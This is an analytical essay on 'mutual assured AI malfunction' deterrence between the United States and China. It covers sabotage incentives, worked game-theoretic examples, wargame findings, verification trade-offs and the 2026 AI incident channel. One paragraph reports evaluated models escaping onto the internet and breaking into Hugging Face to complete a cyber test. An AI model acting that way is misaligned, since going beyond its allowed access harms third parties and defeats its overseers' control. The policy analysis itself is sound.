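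These examples show that a vague threat can discourage behaviour, though the temptation in both is fairly small. A state gains little by blacking out the United States in peacetime. But the leader of a race to superintelligence may think it has a huge amount to gain by going slightly further, and a vague threat lets it believe the next step is still allowed.

### Seeing a bid, and misreading one

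AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to watch each other's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both dangers are real, but reply that they come from the race itself, because states would fear sudden breakthroughs, and might attack because of them, even if nobody had thought of MAIM.

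That reply is partly right. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a state that fears a rival's hidden programme may start a preventive war on suspicion, even without a doctrine of deterrence. But some policies depend more than others on knowing how far a rival has progressed. A state that relies on backup sites and secure computers is no worse off if its estimate is wrong by six months, whereas one that has promised to attack at a certain point may attack the wrong project or miss the right one.

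A state could also mistake an accident for an attack. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. Models undergoing a cyber evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online AI community, to complete their test. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might well have seen the break-in as the first step up Washington's escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to understand the ladder well enough that neither misreads an attack, but this would not help much with an attack that no government had ordered.

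### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is one of the most detailed critiques of MAIM. They write that nuclear deterrence has seven features that make devastating retaliation very likely. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: a clear line, a visible attack, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which are whether a state could still respond after being attacked, whether its response would work, and whether it could keep control of the weapon.

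Hendrycks and Khoja object that several of these features matter only if deterrence works by retaliation. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables a project before anyone can use it. The saboteur therefore does not need to survive a first strike, and its threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme rather than to the standoff with the Soviet Union.

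This answers part of the critique but leaves open whether the victim would retaliate, which is what the saboteur has to worry about. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American government's 2018 review of its nuclear policy did not rule out a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In the first example of the sabotage condition, a laggard that feared being shut out gained 14.25 from an attack and lost 12. If it sees an extra 1% chance of a nuclear exchange worth −500 to it, the loss rises to 17 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. The leader can work this out too and may conclude that the threat is a bluff.

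The leader could even encourage that fear. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centres and hides its progress. They admit that this is risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. If China had already promised to sabotage an American bid, the two promises would create a game of chicken in which both sides had committed not to back down.

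Covert sabotage would lower the risk of retaliation, but it may also be a weaker deterrent, a problem that Hendrycks and colleagues do not resolve. They see an advantage in the many ordinary reasons an AI training run can fail, because these give a saboteur cover. But a developer that blames faulty equipment does not learn which line it crossed. Sabotage can discourage another attempt only if the developer at least suspects that the failure was deliberate and knows what provoked it.

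Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would think of attacking, because training an AI model is normal business today and firing missiles at a data centre would seem outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But views on that changed only after Hiroshima, and there might be no comparable demonstration of superintelligence until it was too late to sabotage it.

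The threat also depends on governments believing that second place would be disastrous. Fearon's doubt that AI could defeat a secure nuclear deterrent therefore weakens the threat as well as the motive for war. Advocates of MAIM could try to persuade governments that he is wrong, but this would also give those governments more reason to race, or to attack a rival that had not crossed any line. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, warns in RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) that seeing the competition as winner-takes-all itself has bad consequences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather deter conflict by making AI companies and their suppliers harder to cripple. Mazarr, another of those critics, similarly prefers restraint and resilience.

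### Sparing a rival that holds back

If the leader expects sabotage whether or not it makes a bid, a threat gives it no reason to hold back. In the last row of the table, restraint is worth 80 and a 33% chance of being stopped is enough to deter a bid. If the leader sees a 30% chance of suffering the same sabotage even without a bid, restraint is worth only 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68, and the chance of stopping a bid has to exceed 53% to deter it.

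Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. This makes the threat stronger but reassurance harder, because the leader would need to satisfy every rival. If five states could each sabotage a data centre, and each independently had a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance that at least one would is about 23%. Russia might be the hardest to satisfy, because it has less AI of its own to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leader's work.

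Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one threatening everyone else. Their argument is persuasive when a state really is seeking dominance. It is less persuasive when a company is training a better model for its customers and a rival government fears a bid for dominance, because each side can then honestly claim to be defending itself.

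A claim of self-defence would also be hard to believe from a state that was itself racing. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would probably escalate. He thinks that if China was worried enough to carry out sabotage, it would be willing to limit its own development in return for an American slowdown. The threat would then work much more like a way to enforce an agreement than like a standoff, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to catch and stop a state that cheated.

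A state has to be able to prove its restraint, which may be difficult if it leaves AI to private companies. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries and then choose in each period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A government cannot show a rival that its companies are complying if it cannot see what they are doing. Verification also becomes less effective as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. This supports the MIRI essay's case for acting early, and it suggests that MAIM would be weakest in the last months before a breakthrough, when governments would most want to rely on it.

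### How likely, and how desirable?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates the prediction from the recommendation and estimates the probability of the prediction. He assumes the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that all three happen.

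These are one person's judgements, and the result would be 39% if each were ten percentage points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. Delaney also describes the 25% as the chance that sabotage and threats of sabotage slow AI by at least six months, but by his definitions such a delay needs only the first two steps, which together have a 42% chance. The other 17 points are cases in which China sabotages American projects and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome that opponents of MAIM fear most. The second step also excludes cases in which the threat alone persuades the United States to hold back, although these would be MAIM's greatest success.

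Whether governments should want MAIM depends on the alternative. Delaney sets out three possibilities: the threats lead to nuclear war, they lead the two countries to slow down together, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Suppose a joint slowdown has an 80% chance of keeping AI under control and would then be worth 70 to the United States, because it has to share the future with China. Suppose racing has a 50% chance of keeping AI under control and would then be worth 100. Nuclear war and losing control of AI are both worth 0. The expected value is 56 for the slowdown and 50 for the race, so the United States should prefer MAIM unless it has more than about an 11% chance of causing a nuclear war.

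If racing had a 60% chance of ending safely, it would be worth 60, and the United States would prefer racing to MAIM even if MAIM carried no risk of war. Racing could also cause a war, which would lower its value. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is therefore about how hard it is to control superintelligence and how bad it would be to share power, and it could persist even among people who agree on how conflicts would escalate.

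Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing to AGI, are open to carefully designed deterrence as an alternative, but they emphasize international cooperation more. This priority seems right because cooperation avoids the risk that someone carries out a deterrent threat, though it may still need some way to deal with a state that breaks the agreement.

A government's view of MAIM also affects how well it should protect its AI companies. Delaney says that supporters of MAIM should not want these companies to reach RAND's highest level of security, because rivals could then neither watch their projects nor disrupt them by cyberattack, and might resort to missiles. Supporters of racing should want data centres fortified and training spread over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep terrorists and rogue states from stealing model weights while leaving projects open to sabotage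 by major powers. This is hard to do, since a weakness that lets in one foreign intelligence service may let in others.

### What players do in exercises

No government has had to decide whether to sabotage a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers ask people to act out the decision. The best documented game is Intelligence Rising, which typically has four teams and whose designers reviewed the 43 sessions mentioned earlier. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The designers have become more concerned about this over time. They have also seen disruptions to chip supplies slow AI progress without stopping it and make the situation less stable.

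TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Because the moderator set those odds, the session is better evidence of what people in that position might try than of how China would respond.

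The MIRI essay gives a first-hand account of several exercises in which the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's projects, including one based on AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides kept going at a slower pace. In none of the games observed by then had espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though the essay calls this a limited sample. If real sabotage worked like this, MAIM would continually slow AI progress but not stop it.

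RAND has built a game called Breakwater to study attacks on a rival's AI programme. According to *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), RAND wants to learn when competitors would turn to cyberattacks or military force, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The paper presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

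*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in another set of RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Carrying out that response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures and some of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran a later series of seven two-hour games to test how the United States might react when it was the target. *Infinite Potential* describes the scenario, in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players, who included former federal officials, struggled to tell protest from foreign interference and to decide on a response in time. An ambiguous attack may therefore escape punishment, but like covert sabotage of a training run,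 it may also fail to deliver any message.

Games like these can reveal options and confusions that a tidy model leaves out, but they are poor at measuring how often something would happen. If none of seven games ended in war, the true rate under the same rules could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. Even after 43 peaceful games, the rate could be nearly 7%, which is high for a war between nuclear powers. Playing more games narrows that range only for the game itself, and its rules may not match the real world. Players also know that nobody will die and that the session will end in a few hours, so they may take risks that a president would not.

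To test deterrence itself, researchers would have to vary the threat. They could run the same scenario many times and tell only half the groups beforehand that a rival would sabotage an intelligence recursion. If leaders who heard the threat attempted a recursion just as often but hid it better, that would be strong evidence against MAIM.

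## What lowers the incentive to spy and sabotage

Under the sabotage condition, a laggard attacks when q(p − p′)(W − L) is greater than c. In the original example, the laggard that feared being shut out gained 14.25 by attacking and lost 12. The margin was only 2.25, so a fairly small change in any one term would stop it from attacking.

| What changes | Starting value | The attack stops paying |
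|---|---|---|
| Value of losing (L) | 5 | Above 20 |
| Chance that sabotage succeeds (q) | 50% | Below about 42% |
| Leader's chance of winning after successful sabotage (p′) | 40% | Above about 45% |
| Cost of attacking (c) | 12 | Above 14.25 |

Smaller changes can be enough together even when none would be enough alone. For example, if L rises to 10, q falls to 45% and c rises to 12.5, the gain is 0.45 × 0.3 × 90 = 12.15, which is less than the cost.

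Spying is harder to discourage because it costs so little. With L at 20, the theft that cut an 8-month lead to 3 months would still be worth about 15.6 to the laggard, down from 18.5.

### Making second place bearable

The leader could promise to share what it wins. If only the leader promises, it has to give up 15 to raise L from 5 to 20. If both sides promise to share if they win, the winner has to give up only slightly more than 7.5, because the laggard then also has less to gain from winning.

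*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe the catastrophe needs to be for a joint pause to be stable. The preprint does not model sabotage.

Any promise about what happens after the race faces the commitment problem, because the winner could break it. Patell and Guest find that a gesture requiring a large sacrifice would not convince rivals that the United States will never "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Suppose the leader would lose 50 units in a preventive war and 40 by making a gesture that prevents it, and an aggressive leader would later gain 30 by trampling its rival. If both kinds of leader make the gesture, a restrained one ends up with −40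 and an aggressive one with −10. Both results are better than war, so both would make the gesture, and the rival could not tell from it which kind of leader it faces.

A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise works better. With a penalty of 40, the aggressive leader gets −10 by trampling and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might have no way to punish a state that had outgrown them. They suggest escrow instead, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise.

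The third party could not return the deposit on a fixed date, because the United States could wait until then and attack the next day. One solution would be to house many American AI chips permanently in a country over which Washington has little control. Americans could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The deposit would have to grow as the United States stood to gain more from breaking its word. Chips abroad might also be easier for a rival to sabotage.

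A more ambitious approach would make trampling impossible. American AI systems could refuse to help with it, or new weapons could be designed to fire only after an enemy had attacked. Patell and Guest point out that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. A system that refused to help with trampling might still help invent a dangerous technology, or build a successor that would not refuse. Such weapons would need sensors that neither side could fool. Several weaker measures together, such as regular diplomacy and closer congressional oversight of covert action, might be enough if rivals are unsure they are in danger.

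Even a believable promise not to threaten a rival's survival might not be enough. To reassure a laggard that fears being shut out, the leader would also have to promise to leave the laggard's key facilities alone.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, proposes a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing the decisive technology and the leader shares its less advanced discoveries before the race ends. The draft compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons and were promised help with civilian nuclear technology.

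In one model, two states build up knowledge one discovery at a time, and any new discovery could turn out to be the decisive one. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. They can make a pact under which only the leader does research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the other state, so its lead stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, they race.

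In one worked example, a state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being decisive. After a decisive discovery, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

| Leader's lead | Laggard prefers | Leader prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | To race | The pact | Race |
| 2 discoveries | The pact | The pact | Pact holds |
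| 3 or more | The pact | To keep its discoveries | Race |

The pact fails if the laggard is very close, because it would rather try to win, or far behind, because it cannot threaten the leader enough to make sharing worthwhile. The exact range of leads over which the pact holds means little for AI, because nobody knows how many discoveries separate the United States and China. With other numbers, the pact can hold over a wider range, or whenever the lead is large enough.

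The leader keeps its side of the deal because the laggard could rejoin the race. If the leader paid in cash instead, its lead would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may reject a cash deal, although Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only cash works.

The pact can survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. The laggard may prefer a steady supply of free discoveries if the decisive one is far off or accidents would do serious harm. This suggests the pact would be weakest near the end of the race.

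Making defeat less painful can undo this pact. If the loser loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader no longer fears a race enough to share, whatever the size of its lead. These two remedies can therefore conflict, though each looks sensible alone.

The model leaves out sabotage. A laggard that could damage the leader's data centre could make threats even from far behind, which might sustain the pact when the lead is larger. The laggard would also have less reason to steal discoveries it was going to receive anyway.

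The nuclear precedent is encouraging but mixed. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Yet Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. One of those studies also finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The politics look harder for AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead with China.

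### Making attacks achieve less

The leader can lower q by guarding or hiding its facilities, and it can raise p′ by keeping backups and spare capacity. If better protection cuts the attack's chance of success from 50% to 40%, an attack would gain the laggard only 11.4, so it no longer attacks. Backups that left the leader with a 46% chance of winning after a successful attack would have the same effect.

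Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy combines this kind of resilience with preparations to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. The preparations also raise L for the United States, because a country that can withstand a rival's AGI has less to fear from coming second. But they would not make China any less afraid of losing, and Chinese leaders might see them as cover for an American attack.

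Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each hides, disperses and hardens its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that no single advance would let either side dominate. If he is right, W − L is modest at each step and moderate protection should be enough. He accepts that this could change if one side foresaw a single threshold that would mean strategic defeat.

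### When hardening provokes an attack

Protection takes time to build, and a rival may attack before the protection is ready. Suppose a laggard thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader would shut it out (L = 5) and a 20% chance that the leader would let it finish later (L = 40), and expects to find out which within a year. Attacking now gains it 0.15 × 88 = 13.2 on average and costs 12, for an average net gain of 1.2. If it waits and attacks only if it learns that the leader would shut it out, it has an 80% chance of a net gain of 2.25, which averages 1.8. It therefore waits, and there is a 20% chance that it never attacks.

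The leader then announces that its new defences will cut an attack's chance of success to 30% within the year. A later attack would bring the laggard at most 8.55, less than its cost, so the laggard now has nothing to gain by waiting and attacks at once.

A calmer laggard, one that put its chance of being shut out at 50%, would not attack, because attacking now would leave it about 0.4 worse off with or without the announcement. A leader is therefore safer if it reassures its rival before it starts building visible defences. It can also begin with protection that leaves almost no time for an early attack. For example, a company can copy model weights to another site within days, while burying a data centre takes years.

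Israel had limited time to attack Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain. Around 2012 the Israeli defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran's programme would soon enter a "zone of immunity" where an Israeli attack could no longer stop it. Israel considered attacking but held back, so a shrinking chance to attack does not always lead to war. The immunity was incomplete, because the United States had heavier bombs and used them on Fordow in 2025.

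### Making retaliation more certain

Suppose the laggard's cost of 12 consists of 4 for the operation itself and a 50% chance of retaliation that would cost it 16. If the chance of retaliation rises to 65%, the total rises to 14.4 and the laggard holds back. The leader could instead threaten a harsher response, but the laggard may not believe a threat out of proportion to the attack.

Mazarr wants each country to be able to retaliate in many different ways, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. He regards this as the real source of nuclear peace in the Cold War, and thinks MAIM reverses it by making first strikes part of the system. But Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that it is hard to credibly threaten retaliation for limited or deniable attacks. Faster and more automatic retaliation would also make a mistaken accusation more dangerous.

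A promise not to attack can also raise the penalty for attacking. Mazarr admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. In the example, though, promises would not have to solve it alone. The laggard would not attack if it would lose slightly more than 2.25 in trade or foreign support by breaking its promise.

### Checking without exposing

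A state may attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to finish. In the earlier intelligence example, one alarming report was enough to make a calm state attack. If an equally accurate inspector then found the rival far behind, the state's estimate of the danger would fall back to 40% and it would wait.

The rival may have good reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it needs. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. If proving compliance takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible even when both sides want one. Coe and Vaynman show that this holds whether one side or both might arm.

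Inspectors who visit a data centre could bring home the same kind of site plan that made an attack more tempting in the intelligence example. If the visit leaves their government 60% sure that its rival is close to finishing, the government attacks, though it would have waited with the same confidence but no plan.

Iraq's experience shows that the fear can be justified. In January 1999 American officials told reporters that American spies had worked undercover on UN inspection teams in Iraq. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraqi military and security sites a few weeks earlier.

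Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to monitor, but the information they provide can also give the other side a military advantage.

AI is a particularly difficult case because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate. Writing in Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to check how it was using AI. Do the proposed ways of verifying AI computing avoid this problem?

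| Method | What it could show | What it could give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | That a large site exists, and roughly how much computing it can do | Little that a rival cannot already see |
| Inspectors inside the building | Which chips are there and, with access to records, what they have been doing | The layout, power supply, cooling and security routines |
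| Chips that enforce or report limits on their own use | Whether the owner has broken an agreed limit | Little if they work, but perhaps control of the chips if they have a flaw |
| A register of all advanced chips | That no large secret project exists | The location of every site, including backups |

Chips that check their own use come closest to avoiding the trade-off, because they could in principle reveal only a yes-or-no answer. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the most flexible designs could take several years to develop. Both countries would also have to trust the hardware. If the chips could stop forbidden training runs, a saboteur who broke into them might be able to stop permitted ones too.

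Checking known chips also cannot reveal unknown ones. To rule out a secret project, Patell and Guest think a rival might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole United States. This tracking would add little risk for the biggest data centres, which satellites can already find, but much more for the hidden backup sites that Mazarr wants. A country cannot hide part of its programme to protect it and also prove that it is hiding nothing.

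Verification of AI computing therefore only partly avoids the trade-off. It looks most promising for checking that large, known sites comply with limits, since inspectors there need not learn much that would help an attack. It looks least promising for proving that no secret project exists.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest aiming instead to make military AI easy to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Inspectors could then leave most civilian AI alone, but separate hardware would also show an attacker which machines to hit.

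An article in War on the Rocks raises a more basic doubt about whether a race that could give one side a lasting monopoly offers any basis for an agreement. Some arms control agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are roughly equal and both vulnerable, which rivals in such a race may not accept. Verification wouldn't give them a reason to want an agreement, because it can only show whether a rival is keeping one.

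### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that China's calls the technology AI.

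According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. The September agreement had produced a plan for a channel, but on the eve of the summit public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

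Experts who spoke to VOA mostly expected the channel to deal with accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also included deliberate attacks that use AI, which differ from attacks on the facilities where companies develop AI.

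The channel could still prevent some retaliation. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, a prompt warning from Washington would be fairly believable, because governments rarely volunteer embarrassing news. But if a government denied sabotaging a data centre, the denial should not change the victim's mind unless it came with evidence, because a guilty government would deny it just as firmly as an innocent one. That evidence might reveal how the accused country runs its own networks.

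In what they have published about the dialogue and the channel, neither government promises not to attack AI facilities. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of where these are. Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear sites since the agreement, despite fighting in 1999 and 2025. The agreement may explain only a little of this restraint, because both countries have nuclear weapons and could retaliate.

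A similar agreement for AI would not require inspectors to enter any building, and the lists would reveal little about large data centres that satellites had not already shown. But it would protect only the sites that each side chose to declare, and each would have to decide whether to list its backups.
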